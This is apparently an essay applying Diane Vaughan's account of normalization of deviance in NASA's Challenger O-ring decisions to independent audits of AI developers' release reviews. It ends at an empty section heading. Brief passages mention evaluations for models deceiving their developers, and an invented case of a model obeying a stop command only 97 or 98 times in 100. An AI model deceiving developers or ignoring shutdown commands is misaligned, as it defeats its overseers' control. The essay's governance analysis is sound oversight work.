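# Normalization of deviance at NASA and what it means for auditing AI developers

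## What is normalization of deviance, and what does auditing an AI developer mean?

Normalization of deviance is the process by which a group comes to treat a departure from its own standard as normal because earlier departures ended without disaster. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named it in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, her 1996 study of how the US space agency NASA decided to launch the space shuttle Challenger on January 28, 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had burned through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were meant to seal. NASA had known since 1981 that O-rings were being scorched in flight, but it kept flying. In 2003 a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up on its way home because a piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. NASA had also known for years that foam was falling off, and had kept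 flying.

Companies that build AI models test them before each release. When some results are worse or stranger than expected, someone decides whether to go ahead. To learn whether a company was gradually becoming more willing to accept such results, an outsider would have to look at those decisions one after another.

### How the standard moves

Vaughan's definition turns on official decisions more than on attitudes. Engineers would find damage on a returned booster and at first read it as a sign of danger, since the design was not performing as predicted. After analysis, the same engineers would reinterpret it in their formal risk assessment as "acceptable and non-deviant", to use the words of Vaughan's *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (1997), an article that draws lessons from the case for people who fight wildfires. In the book the process runs through five steps:

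1. A signal of potential danger appears.
2. Officials formally acknowledge the danger.
3. Engineers and managers review the evidence.
4. Officials formally accept the risk.
5. The shuttle flies.

The next signal starts a new round, and the outcome depends on what people compare the signal with. At NASA they compared it with what the last round had accepted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a design allows no wear on a seal, but the first flight causes 2 millimetres. Analysis shows that the seal would still hold at 4, so 4 becomes the working limit. A later flight causes 5, only 1 more than the accepted limit, and a new test shows the seal holding at 7, so the limit rises to 7. Nobody proposed moving the limit from 0 to 7 in one step, and such a proposal would probably have failed.

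The first acceptance matters most because it sets the precedent. One manager told Vaughan that after accepting the first anomaly "you can't go back." The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the official inquiry into the second accident, describes the same pattern for foam as for O-rings. Engineers added each worse result to their "experience base", which they then used to justify accepting the next one. The Board adopted this comparison as its own finding, but it is weaker confirmation of Vaughan's interpretation than it looks because, according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), she largely wrote the chapter that makes it.

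Vaughan argues that step 3 kept producing the same answer because of the form in which bad news arrived. Some signals were mixed. A damaged flight would be followed by a repair and then several clean flights, which seemed to prove that the repair had worked. Other signals were weak because the circumstances looked too unusual to recur, such as the run of exceptionally cold Florida nights before a launch in January 1985. By the middle of 1985, damage had become routine. It appeared on every flight, about as the engineers had predicted, and they took the match between prediction and result as evidence that they understood the joint. Something also went wrong on every shuttle flight, so the mere existence of a problem did not stand out.

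### The culture of production and structural secrecy

Vaughan does not think this cycle would have lasted so long by itself, and she adds two ideas to explain why nothing interrupted it.

The culture of production is the set of shared assumptions under which schedule and cost count as ordinary parts of doing the job well. NASA had promised Congress that the shuttle would provide routine transport to space and largely pay for itself, so funding came to depend on launching often. After the fourth flight, the agency's leaders declared the shuttle "operational", although it was still in many ways experimental. Vaughan found that nobody had to tell the engineers to hurry, because they knew that a hunch was not enough to stop the schedule for more tests as long as the data indicated the boosters were safe. NASA did stop for clear threats. *System Effects*, Vaughan's 2005 chapter comparing the two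 accidents, points out that the agency halted flights over a cracked fuel duct. But engineers could not get time and money for ambiguous problems that the vehicle seemed to be tolerating. In *four questions for diane vaughan*, a 2018 interview for the ASA Culture Section, Vaughan said that small groups of engineers produced a belief in acceptable risk, and the culture of production in the wider organization pushed it forward.

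Structural secrecy means that specialization and hierarchy keep the people responsible for oversight from seeing how serious a problem is, even if nobody is hiding anything. At NASA, each level relied on the level below for its engineering analysis. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that doubts dropped out as the analysis moved up, partly because each stage had to be briefer than the last and partly because each had to reach a consensus. The internal safety staff depended on the shuttle program for money and could not run their own tests. An outside safety panel was independent but inspected only occasionally.

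Vaughan disagrees here with the presidential commission that investigated Challenger under William Rogers. The commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* puts much of the blame on poor communication, saying that the people who approved the launch did not know the recent history of the O-rings. Vaughan answers that everyone at the agency knew about the damage, and that what mattered was how they had come to define its risk. Some testimony fits both accounts. Jesse Moore, who ran NASA's space flight office, told the commission that he had learned of O-ring erosion at a 1985 review, where he was assured that a higher test pressure would minimize or eliminate it. He knew about the erosion but misjudged how serious it was. An examiner who checked only whether senior managers had been told about the problem would have found nothing wrong.

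### How this differs from breaking the rules

From the archives, Vaughan concluded that NASA managers had followed all of the agency's launch decision rules and that the Challenger accident resulted from conformity. Even the Thiokol engineers who objected the night before the launch had repeatedly signed off on the boosters as an acceptable flight risk. Vaughan had been looking for a case of an organization violating its own rules, and she told Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that the official report had seemed to describe one, with "amoral, calculating managers".

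The difference between knowingly breaking a rule and normalizing a deviation matters in practice to anyone who investigates organizations. People who knowingly break a rule have a reason to hide it, but people who have normalized a deviation believe they are meeting the standard, so they will explain their reasoning if asked and leave signed paperwork behind.

Her claim about the rules is probably a little too strong. In 1985 the booster project office at NASA's Marshall center in Alabama responded to O-ring damage by placing a "launch constraint" on coming flights, a formal record of a safety problem serious enough to justify not launching. The project manager then waived the constraint flight after flight. NASA's procedures required project offices to report any such constraint to the next level up, and the Rogers Commission was surprised to learn that nobody outside Marshall had heard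 of this one. So an ordinary check of conduct against the rules that year would have found a reporting violation, but not the more important problem, the slow change in what counted as acceptable damage, because the rules allowed it.

### How NASA handled an anomaly on paper

An anomaly is a result that the design, specification or prediction did not allow for. NASA had an elaborate system for dealing with anomalies, and the official reports on both accidents use its terms throughout.

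The Flight Readiness Review was a series of meetings held before each launch at four levels of the program. According to the Rogers Commission, it began at Level IV, where contractors such as Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, certified in writing that their hardware was ready. Project managers at NASA's centers reviewed those certificates at Level III, and the program manager at the Johnson center in Houston did the same for the whole vehicle at Level II. The head of space flight led the Level I conference about two weeks before launch. A last meeting, 24 hours before liftoff, was supposed to close any open items and address new or continuing anomalies.

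Separately, analysts classified every component by the worst that could happen if it failed. A part was Criticality 1 if its failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew and it had no backup. Criticality 1R, with R for redundant, covered parts that had a backup, so that both would have to fail to cause the same loss. Categories 2 and 2R covered parts whose failure could lose the mission, and category 3 covered everything else. The program required systems to survive one failure and still bring the mission to a safe end. A Criticality 1 part could not meet this requirement, so it could fly only with a waiver, which is formal permission to proceed without meeting a requirement. NASA moved the booster joint from 1R to 1 in December 1982 and granted its waiver in March 1983. The file included a written "rationale for retention", an argument for keeping the part as it was.

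NASA also had a label for problems in flight, the In-Flight Anomaly. When managers declared one, a named office had to resolve the problem, or show it to be harmless, before the next launch. The recorded decision that the problem was fixed, explained, accepted or closed without action is called the anomaly's disposition. A 1981 letter from the program manager required a form, briefing charts and signatures for this process, all to be kept in a permanent record. But the Rogers Commission found that the reporting rules were scattered over many documents, with little agreement on which one applied.

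Some definitions allowed the standard to move. The Rogers Commission itself defined anomalies as "unexpected events or unexplained departures from past experience". If past experience is the baseline, damage stops being anomalous once it has happened often enough. After Challenger, NASA sorted problems into "out-of-family" and "in-family". In-family problems were ones like those engineers had seen before, and NASA put foam strikes in that group. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought "in-family" a strange term for a violation of the shuttle's requirements. The Board also repeated a House of Representatives committee's 1986 judgement that the readiness reviews had worked exactly as designed, and that nobody could expect them to stop a flight over a flaw that project managers had already accepted.

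### How an AI developer decides on a release

A release review is the decision process an AI developer goes through before deploying a model to its own staff or the public. Companies arrange it differently, but most now tie it to a safety framework, a published policy stating which test results or capabilities require which safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organization that tests AI models, compares the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one by December 2025.

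The review starts from evaluations, which are tests of the model that developers typically run during training, before deployment and afterwards. Many measure dangerous capabilities, such as how far the model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. Others look at behaviour, such as whether the model deceives its developers. Testers must try hard to draw out everything the model can do, because a weak test makes a dangerous model look safe.

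The developer then compares the results with the thresholds in its framework. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk before the company deploys a model that reaches a "High" capability level, and it requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches a "Critical" level. METR counted nine frameworks with capability thresholds, nine with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. The frameworks differ a good deal in precision. xAI leaned on numerical benchmarks, whereas Microsoft chose qualitative levels to stay flexible while the science is young. Microsoft's choice is reasonable, but a change in how a developer interprets a phrase like "meaningful uplift" is harder to spot than a changed number.

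People with the authority to do so then approve the release, usually on the advice of an internal group. At OpenAI, for example, the Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models that the thresholds are based on. Finally, the developer publishes a model report, often called a "system card", with the main test results and its reasons for thinking the release acceptable. The company writes this summary for outsiders, and arguments over awkward results normally stay inside the company.

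The parallel with NASA is real but loose. Both NASA and AI developers speak of acceptable risk, which is reasonable because no one could fly a shuttle or release a powerful model with no risk at all. But under the shuttle's design, O-rings were not supposed to burn and foam was not supposed to strike the orbiter. Nobody designs a trained model's behaviour this way, and developers' risk thresholds mostly concern what a model can do. METR found that only some of the developers' frameworks cover the possibility that a model deceives its developers about its aims. Where a company has set no written limit for a kind of behaviour, the easiest baseline to use is the previous model. Suppose a developer expects its model to obey a stop command every time, but in tests the model obeys 98 times in 100. The team releases it with extra monitoring. The next model obeys 97 times, and the team accurately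 records the result as "in line with the previous model".

### What a governance audit examines

A governance audit is an independent examination of how an organization makes and records its decisions about risk, not a test of its models. A tester would run the stop command a few hundred times and report the percentage of successes. An auditor would ask who decided that 97% was good enough, what figure the team had written down before the test, and whether the people who signed off knew that the figure had once been 100%. Auditors mostly read documents chronologically and talk to the people who wrote them.

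Better measurement does not replace this. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors accurately measured the burn on an O-ring at 0.053 inches, but no one reported it at the next Level I readiness review.

Developers have at least accepted oversight in principle. All twelve frameworks include some provision for internal or external accountability, although METR describes these as "intentions", and California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. Such a law lends itself to a compliance audit, which checks whether a company did what its own policy required. A compliance audit of NASA in 1985 would have found the unreported launch constraint but very likely passed everything else, because the joint had a waiver, the reviews had been signed and every decision to fly had an engineering analysis behind it. An audit for normalization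 of deviance would have had to track how the standard itself was changing while every flight was still returning safely. Can auditors detect that process at an AI developer before harm occurs?

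## How did damaged O-rings come to be accepted before Challenger?

The shuttle's booster rockets have a complete history that can be used to study this question. After the accident, the Rogers Commission collected the charts that NASA and contractor managers had shown one another before each flight. *Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems*, an appendix to the commission's main report, pairs the damage that inspectors found in the joints with what managers told the next review.

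### The joint and its two seals

Thiokol shipped the booster motors by rail from Utah to Florida, so it built the steel cases in segments for crews to stack at the launch site. Crews connected the segments at field joints, the kind that failed on Challenger. A similar nozzle joint connected the case to the nozzle at the bottom. In a field joint, a tongue on the rim of one segment fit into a groove on the rim of the next, and two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, closed the gap between the metal surfaces. Putty filled the space between the O-rings and the burning fuel. At ignition, pressure was supposed to push the putty towards the O-rings, compressing the air in between and pressing the primary O-ring into the gap. A secondary O-ring sat behind it in case the primary did not seal.

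NASA and Thiokol originally expected no O-ring erosion because they did not expect hot gas to touch the rubber at all, according to *An Accident Rooted in History*, the Rogers Commission report's chapter on the joint.

The first reason for doubt came from a 1977 test in which engineers filled a motor case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The two sides of the joint bent apart when they should have bent together. This "joint rotation" loosened the O-rings and could leave the secondary O-ring out of contact with the surface it was meant to seal. Thiokol did not think the rotation would cause significant problems, but Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, disagreed. In January 1979 he drafted a memo, which his branch chief John Miller signed, calling Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". An O-ring manufacturer told Ray that the joint required the seal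 to do more than it was designed to do.

Marshall's managers sided with Thiokol. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in NASA's own history of the Marshall center, attributes this mainly to full-scale motors repeatedly firing on the test stand without leaking. The managers also trusted Thiokol's longer experience with solid rockets. So before any shuttle had flown, they had already given more weight to successful firings than to a test that contradicted the design.

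### How erosion became "acceptable"

Nobody mentioned the 0.053-inch O-ring burn on STS-2, the second shuttle flight, at any level of the next flight's reviews. Marshall told NASA headquarters about it but did not enter it in its own problem-tracking system. Engineers thought that hot gas had come through a hole in the putty about as wide as a pencil, and they expected to prevent such holes by refrigerating the putty before assembly. At this stage they thought they had dealt with the problem, and nobody argued that erosion was acceptable.

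By late 1982, further tests had persuaded Marshall's managers that Ray was right about the secondary O-ring, and they moved the joint from Criticality 1R to 1. On March 17, 1983, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, told the Level I review for STS-6 that the change was not an open item. Headquarters did not approve the necessary waiver until March 28, a week before launch. Two managers at the Johnson center later told investigators that headquarters had approved it so that STS-6 could fly. Michael Weeks, who signed it, denied this and told the Rogers Commission that people had thought the booster "one of the least worrisome things we had in the program".

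O-ring erosion occurred again in February 1984, on flight 41-B, in one field joint and one nozzle joint. This time Thiokol filed a problem report, and at a readiness review in March its engineers described the damage on STS-2 and STS-6, which had not come up at any earlier review. On March 8, at a review one level higher, the word "acceptable" was used for the first time.

Thiokol's engineers accepted damaged O-rings because they concluded that the joint would hold despite the damage. They believed that the damage came from a thin jet of gas passing through a hole in the putty. The jet would last only until it filled the small space in front of the O-ring, so it could remove only so much rubber, and Thiokol calculated the most it could remove as 0.090 inch. In the laboratory, an O-ring with slightly more cut away, 0.095 inch, still sealed at 3,000 pounds per square inch, about three times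 the pressure in the motor.

The reviews had relied on a calculated worst case of 0.090 inch of erosion and a limit of 0.095 inch, a margin of about 5 percent in a part whose failure would kill the crew. Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that the safety factor was about two and a half, because later tests had shown an O-ring sealing with 0.125 inch missing and the worst erosion found in any field joint was 0.053 inch. Alton Keel, the Commission's executive director, had to remind him of the figures the reviews had used. Both men had the arithmetic roughly right, but Mulloy was comparing a limit with the worst damage seen so far, while Keel was using the worst damage predicted.

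Several engineers were uneasy in 1984. Keith Coates at Marshall called Thiokol's plans for solving the problem "very weak". Miller warned that missing putty could cause both O-rings to burn. George Morefield, chief engineer at another booster contractor, knew the Titan rocket, whose similar joints had flown more than a thousand times without a failure. The day after the March 8 review, he wrote to Mulloy that he thought the shuttle's joint was more likely to fail. NASA had cited the Titan's record as a reason for confidence in its written case for keeping the joint, which was the basis for the 1983 waiver.

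The Level I review in late March approved the next flight, 41-C, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". This is the clearest point at which the official standard changed. According to the Marshall history, Marshall diluted a standard of no erosion into one of acceptable erosion with a numerical margin.

On April 5, 1984, the day before 41-C launched, Hans Mark, NASA's deputy administrator, sent Mulloy an order for a formal review of how the joints were sealed. NASA classed the order as outside the Flight Readiness Review, so flights could continue without waiting for the review. Mulloy's colleague Lawrence Wear, who managed the motor, passed the job to Thiokol and asked the company to determine whether the erosion, which NASA had already accepted, was acceptable and, if so, why. The answer was due on May 30, 1984, but Thiokol sent only a plan of work that month, and its tests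 went slowly. Mark and the head of space flight, James Abrahamson, left the agency that spring, and headquarters stopped pressing for the answer. Thiokol delivered its full answer on August 19, 1985, after nine more flights.

### From "allowable" to "no anomalies"

Inspectors found O-ring erosion after twelve of the 24 flights before Challenger's last. The table draws on an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report. NASA named flights by a code from 1984, so the names are not in order.

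| Flight | Launched | Deepest erosion (inches) | What later readiness reviews heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2 | November 1981 | 0.053 | Nothing at the next flight's reviews |
| 41-B | February 1984 | 0.040 | "Acceptable" |
| 41-C | April 1984 | 0.034 | Described at a first review, dropped before Level I |
| 41-D | August 1984 | 0.046 | "Allowable" |
| 51-C | January 1985 | 0.038 | "Acceptable risk" |
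| 51-D | April 1985 | 0.068 | Nothing |
| 51-B | April 1985 | 0.171 | "Closed" |
| 51-G | June 1985 | 0.023 | Nothing |
| 51-I | August 1985 | 0.064 | "Within experience base" |
| 61-A | October 1985 | 0.075 | "Within previously accepted experience" |
| 61-B | November 1985 | 0.039 | Described at a first review, then "No 61-B flight anomalies" at Level I |
| 61-C | January 1986 | 0.011 | "No 61-C Flight Anomalies" |

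In September 1984 Mulloy's charts compared the "maximum erosion possible" with the "erosion allowable", although the design still allowed none. Calling erosion "allowable" went further than calling it "acceptable", because it sounded like something the designers had provided for rather than something a person had to accept. Flight 41-D had also produced a new effect, known as blow-by, in which soot got past a primary O-ring. This meant that the O-ring had briefly failed to seal, but the 0.090 calculation assumed that it did seal.

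Blow-by was much worse on 51-C in January 1985, the coldest launch until then. Black grease covered 110 degrees of arc behind one primary O-ring, and heat had reached a secondary O-ring for the first time. Mulloy sent Wear an urgent message asking for every past case of erosion and the reasons for accepting it. He added that if Thiokol did not have everything ready, he wanted to see the logic on a chart with blanks. On February 8, Thiokol gave its most detailed briefing yet. Thiokol raised cold as a factor, admitted that the same thing might happen on the next flight, and concluded that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable". Four days later, the charts for the next board listed the item as closed and the blow-by as an "acceptable risk". At the Level I review on February 21, Mulloy used only two charts and did not mention temperature.

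Those charts gave limited exposure and redundancy as the reasons. NASA had formally ruled two years earlier that the joint was not redundant, although managers later testified that they still expected the backup to work in nearly all cases. The charts also cited the 41-C review as evidence, but that year-old decision had accepted a different kind of damage.

By this time, shuttles were launching before inspections from the previous flight were finished. Thiokol did not take apart one of 51-B's nozzle joints until June 25, 1985, eight weeks after launch and eight days after the next shuttle had flown. The Rogers Commission found no mention of the nozzle damage on 51-D or 51-G in any readiness review, even though the erosion on 51-D was the deepest found up to then.

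After flight 51-B, Thiokol found that gas had burned 0.171 inch into a primary O-ring that had never sealed, and had eroded the secondary behind it by 0.032 inch. The damage to the primary was more than twice the maximum Thiokol had predicted, which it had recently lowered to 0.070 inch. The engineers traced the failure to the leak check, in which crews pumped nitrogen between the two O-rings before flight to see whether the primary held. Because the putty alone could withstand 100 pounds per square inch and so hide a faulty O-ring, they decided to test at 200.

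Raising the test pressure was a sensible answer to the fault they had identified, but it made another one worse. High-pressure nitrogen blew holes in the putty, and hot gas came through them. Nozzle joints had shown damage on 12 percent of flights when crews tested at 50 pounds and 56 percent at 100, and would later show it on 88 percent at 200. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, told the Rogers Commission that the company had realized higher test pressure meant more erosion. On July 2, 1985, Mulloy presented the 51-B damage to Level I as closed, with the new test pressure as the remedy. He gave a reason for accepting erosion of a secondary O-ring that no one had presented at a review before, and did not mention that the damage was more than twice the predicted maximum. Two years later, in an interview quoted in the Marshall history, he said that this was the fatal error of engineering judgement,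 if there had been one.

After 51-B, the experience base included erosion as deep as 0.171 inch. The 0.075 inch on 61-A fell within that range, and the reviews gave it one line. They also passed over blow-by in two of 61-A's field joints, the first trouble in a field joint since January. In December the reports to Level I stopped mentioning damage at all, although 61-B's erosion and blow-by had come up at a lower-level review nine days earlier. The last of these reports read "No 61-C Flight Anomalies". That may have meant only that nobody had looked, because the boosters had not been available for inspection when Marshall's reviews ended two days earlier.

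Mulloy later explained that because NASA accepted and expected erosion, it was no longer an anomaly to resolve before the next flight. After the accident, Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle program at Level II in Houston, checked the files and found that Marshall had not logged the erosion as an anomaly, so the reports that should have tracked it from flight to flight did not exist.

### The launch constraint

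In July 1985, Marshall placed a formal constraint on launches because a secondary O-ring had burned on 51-B. It appears in a tracking report dated July 10, eight days after Mulloy told headquarters that the problem was closed. The constraint covered only the nozzle joint. At a hearing on May 2, 1986, the astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the Rogers Commission, asked Mulloy why he had not put one on the field joint too. Both joints relied on the same kind of analysis, which 51-B had just shown to be wrong. Mulloy replied that until then the primary O-rings had always sealed, so a burned secondary had seemed more serious.

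On a plain reading of Marshall's own rule, the O-ring erosion should have held up the next launch because it might recur. Under a September 1980 memo, every open problem with a part rated Criticality 1, 1R, 2 or 2R was to be a launch constraint until someone had fixed it or had good reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. The field joint was rated Criticality 1 and had had an open problem report since February 1984, but the report's entry under launch constraints was "none". The reason given was the 0.095-inch erosion test, though the same entry acknowledged that more erosion was possible. Mulloy would probably have answered that the problem to prevent was a leak, since he later described the matter as "an O-ring erosion problem not a joint leak problem".

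Mulloy lifted the nozzle constraint for six flights in a row, 51-F to 61-C. According to the Marshall history, NASA required project, engineering and quality staff to approve each waiver, but Mulloy had imposed the constraint and also had the authority to lift it. He thought it required him to show, at each readiness review, that the latest damage was within the experience base and that the earlier analysis still held. William Rogers, the commission's chairman, asked whether "address it" just meant think about it. Russell thought a constraint meant that no launch could proceed until everyone agreed the problem was under control, and said he had not known this one existed. The Rogers Commission found no mention of the constraint or its waivers in any readiness review document, even though Mulloy's less strict interpretation also called for the damage to be addressed at those reviews.

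In September 1985, James Kingsbury, Marshall's head of engineering, wrote that the O-ring seals needed priority attention. But in December, by Russell's account, Kingsbury wanted to close problems that had been open for six months or more. Russell listed 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problems, including tests that Thiokol had not yet run. Rogers asked why he would close a problem he was still trying to fix. "Because I was asked to do it," Russell said. On January 23, 1986, five days before Challenger's launch, Marshall's staff marked the O-ring reports closed in the tracking system. Mulloy and Wear testified that this was a clerical error and that they had rejected the request to close them. Because of the entry, the quality staff did not raise the O-rings during Challenger's reviews.

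Engineers worked on a better joint throughout. In August 1985, the briefing that answered Mark's order gave headquarters the full history of the damage, in which gas had eroded 5 of 111 primary O-rings in field joints and 12 of 47 in nozzle joints. Thiokol called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint the most critical concern. It recommended an "accelerated pace" of repair but said it was safe to keep flying in the meantime. NASA expected a permanent fix to take 27 months. Thiokol's task force had five full-time engineers in a workforce of about 2,500, and one of its managers, Robert Ebeling, opened an October report with the word "HELP!" Thiokol's contract did not encourage a faster repair. The company could earn up to 14 percent of the contract's value for low cost and prompt delivery but at most 1 percent for safety, and it faced no penalty for flight anomalies.

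### The night before the launch

On January 27, 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time the next morning. Thiokol's engineers, among them the O-ring specialist Roger Boisjoly, told Marshall by teleconference that NASA should not launch with the O-rings below 53°F, their temperature on flight 51-C. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy head of engineering, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a flight, and that under it NASA might have to wait until April.

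Thiokol's people left the call to confer for half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, then told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers reversed the recommendation. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, did not tell Aldrich about the dispute.

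Lund's testimony, in the Rogers Commission's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, is probably the most revealing account of that evening. He said that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly, but this time it was trying to prove that the motor would not work. Thiokol could not prove this. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he could not. His limit of 53°F also came from past experience, since it was the coldest temperature at which a shuttle had flown and returned. For two years, managers and engineers at Thiokol and Marshall had treated damage within past experience as safe, which left them no agreed way to judge a launch outside it.

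### Misconduct or mistake?

The Rogers Commission thought that the people who approved the launch would very probably have refused if they had known the joint's history and known that the engineers still opposed the launch. It criticized Marshall for trying to contain serious problems internally, and found that Thiokol's management had reversed itself to accommodate a major customer. On the earlier decisions to keep flying with damaged O-rings, it adopted the view of one of its members, the physicist Richard Feynman, who compared them to Russian roulette. He said NASA lowered its standards a little each time because it had got away with doing so the time before.

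In *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986), the House Committee on Science and Technology concluded that the underlying cause was years of poor technical decisions by top NASA and contractor staff, not poor communication. It found that information about the joint had reached every level of shuttle management. The committee also thought that pressure to reach 24 flights a year had contributed directly to unsafe launches, and accepted that Congress had helped create that pressure.

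In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recounts choosing the three most controversial rule violations in the Commission's report to study in depth. In the thirteenth month, she found that NASA's rules had allowed all three. She dropped her hypothesis of misconduct, used more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents to rebuild the history of booster decisions from 1977 on, and concluded that the accident came from "mistake, not misconduct". She told Discover's *Looking Back at the Challenger Disaster* that the managers were as surprised as everyone else.

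The men who opposed the launch testified in 1986, ten years before Diane Vaughan's book, and some of what they said fits her account badly. Boisjoly testified that he felt management was under great pressure to launch, and that no engineer in the room ever spoke in favour of it. He had written to Lund in July 1985 that the "mistakenly accepted position" had been to fly without fear of failure, and that a failed field joint would result in loss of life. Ebeling said he had come to believe Thiokol should ship no more motors until someone fixed the seals. So at least a few people close to the joint had stopped regarding the damage as normal by the second half of 1985.

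But the dissenters' evidence does not support a story of knowing recklessness either. Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission that he had a "comfort basis" for flying in ordinary conditions, and that he would never deny managers the right to decide after hearing an engineer. Ebeling, asked whether he had voiced his view, said "not to the right people". Vaughan did not ignore the dissenters. Boisjoly and Ray taught her how the joint worked, according to *Risk in the rules* (Davies 1996), an interview with her.

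On the main point, the House committee and Vaughan are more convincing than the Rogers Commission, which emphasized what senior managers had not been told. Headquarters heard the 0.090 and 0.095 figures in March 1984 and approved the flight. In August 1985 it heard nearly everything except the test results on cold rubber, and shuttles kept flying. The Rogers Commission itself judged the August briefing detailed enough to require a fix before the next launch, which is hard to reconcile with its emphasis. But the 1980 memo further weakens Vaughan's claim that managers followed the rules, and the House committee thought that Reinartz may have broken NASA's policy by not reporting the teleconference.

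If the accident happened because facts were kept from senior managers, a compliance audit is close to the right tool, since it finds missing reports. A thorough audit of Marshall in December 1985 could have found the unreported nozzle constraint, an open Criticality 1 problem with no constraint on it, an order from headquarters answered more than a year late, and paperwork that still rated the field joint 1R. These findings would have been useful, but Marshall could have corrected them all in a week or two and launched the same boosters, because no rule set a limit on erosion. If Vaughan is right, the decisions that mattered most would have passed the audit.

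On the night before the launch, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, argued that the motor was qualified only for temperatures between 40 and 90°F. Mulloy replied that the 40-degree limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called this asinine, because the propellant was so massive that even several hours at 100 below zero would cool it by only a few degrees. An auditor checking the launch against the written limit would have compared 55 with 40 and approved it, even though the O-rings were at about 31°F.

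## Did NASA's own reviews and outside panels notice?

Other groups were watching the booster managers' work. NASA had safety offices at headquarters and at its centers, Congress had given it an outside advisory panel, and the agency sometimes set up special teams to examine the whole shuttle. Several of these groups put nearly the right warning in writing, but NASA still lost two shuttles.

Overseers at NASA failed in three ways. Sometimes they didn't see a problem, sometimes they saw it but said nothing, and sometimes they raised it without effect. These failures need different remedies, because better data helps an overseer who cannot see a problem but not one whom managers are free to ignore.

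### The committee that asked for tests

In 1980, a year before the first shuttle flight, NASA set up a Verification/Certification Committee to judge whether the vehicle was fit to fly. After meeting the booster managers, its propulsion specialists had doubts about the joint. According to the Rogers Commission, they pointed out that the leak check pushed the primary O-ring the wrong way, so at ignition the ring would have to cross its groove before it could seal. They were also unsure how the putty would affect the joint. One of the two O-rings had leaked when engineers burst a motor case to measure its strength.

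In May 1980 the committee recommended full-scale tests in which NASA would fire motors with the propellant at 40 to 90°F and burst another case with one O-ring removed. The burst test would have shown whether a single ring could hold. The committee considered the existing evidence inadequate for regular operations and marginal for the first flight.

NASA replied that the tests it had already done, together with some under way on a lighter case, met the intent of the request. Its list included seven motor firings and, apparently, the 1977 water-pressure test that had first shown the joint opening when it should have closed. The committee had warned NASA about the joint before the first shuttle flight, but in September it accepted this answer in place of the new tests it had requested and declared the motor's certification satisfactory.

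The committee had also weakened its own case. It listed the backup O-ring as a concern but added that, as it understood from a telephone conference, the ring was there mainly to test the first one and NASA did not require a backup. George Hardy, a former manager of the booster project, told the Rogers Commission that this understanding was "totally foreign" to him because the design did require a backup.

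Ten weeks after the committee signed off, NASA rated the joint 1R on its list of critical parts, meaning that it had a working backup. The same entry said that nobody knew whether the secondary O-ring would seal once the pressure passed about 40 percent of its maximum. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, read that wording after the accident and said he would call it Criticality 1. The analysts had recorded the problem, but anyone who looked only at the rating would have thought the backup worked. NASA kept the rating for the first five flights.

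### The safety staff nobody mentioned

After many hours of testimony, the Rogers Commission realized that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had thought to invite them to the teleconference on the night before the launch, and none of them sat on the team that made the key decisions during the countdown. Aldrich listed five failures of communication or organization that affected the launch decision. The Commission's *The Silent Safety Program* traces four of them to the safety program: missing reporting requirements, weak trend analysis, misstated criticality and the absence of safety staff from critical discussions.

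Until 1983, the project offices had to report all problems with flight-critical hardware, and any trends in them, to the program office in Houston. That year NASA limited the requirement to problems with shared hardware and the physical connections between elements. Martin Raines, the director of safety, reliability and quality assurance at the Johnson center, submitted the change, which ended reports that might have alerted his own office to problems. He said in 1986 that the old requirements had not been productive once the shuttle was operational. Marshall went on issuing a monthly list of open problems, but in 1984 and 1985 only one copy went to Johnson, to an engineer in the flight control division.

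Marshall's quality staff had the O-ring data but never assembled it. In the first nine flights, inspectors found O-ring trouble in only one field joint. From the tenth flight on, more than half the missions had some. A simple count would have shown the change. Wiley Bunn, who ran quality assurance at Marshall, admitted that once someone arranged the figures properly, "the data just jumps off the page at you." The count would also have prompted someone to ask what else had changed at about that time. The Commission found several possible causes, including a new putty, a higher leak-check pressure, a new assembly contractor and an end to O-ring inspections at the launch site.

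Bunn's staff also kept labeling the field joint 1R on problem reports after NASA had reclassified it as Criticality 1. The contractor that tracked problems for Marshall still listed the joint as 1R on March 7, 1986, more than five weeks after the accident.

Staffing explains some of this. The chief engineer at headquarters, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. Bunn reported to Marshall's director of science and engineering, whose organization developed the hardware Bunn was supposed to check.

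The Commission seems optimistic in thinking that a working safety program might have prevented the accident. Headquarters heard most of the joint's history in August 1985 and kept flying, so a good trend chart from Bunn's office might have made no difference unless somebody outside the program could have stopped a launch.

### Independence on paper

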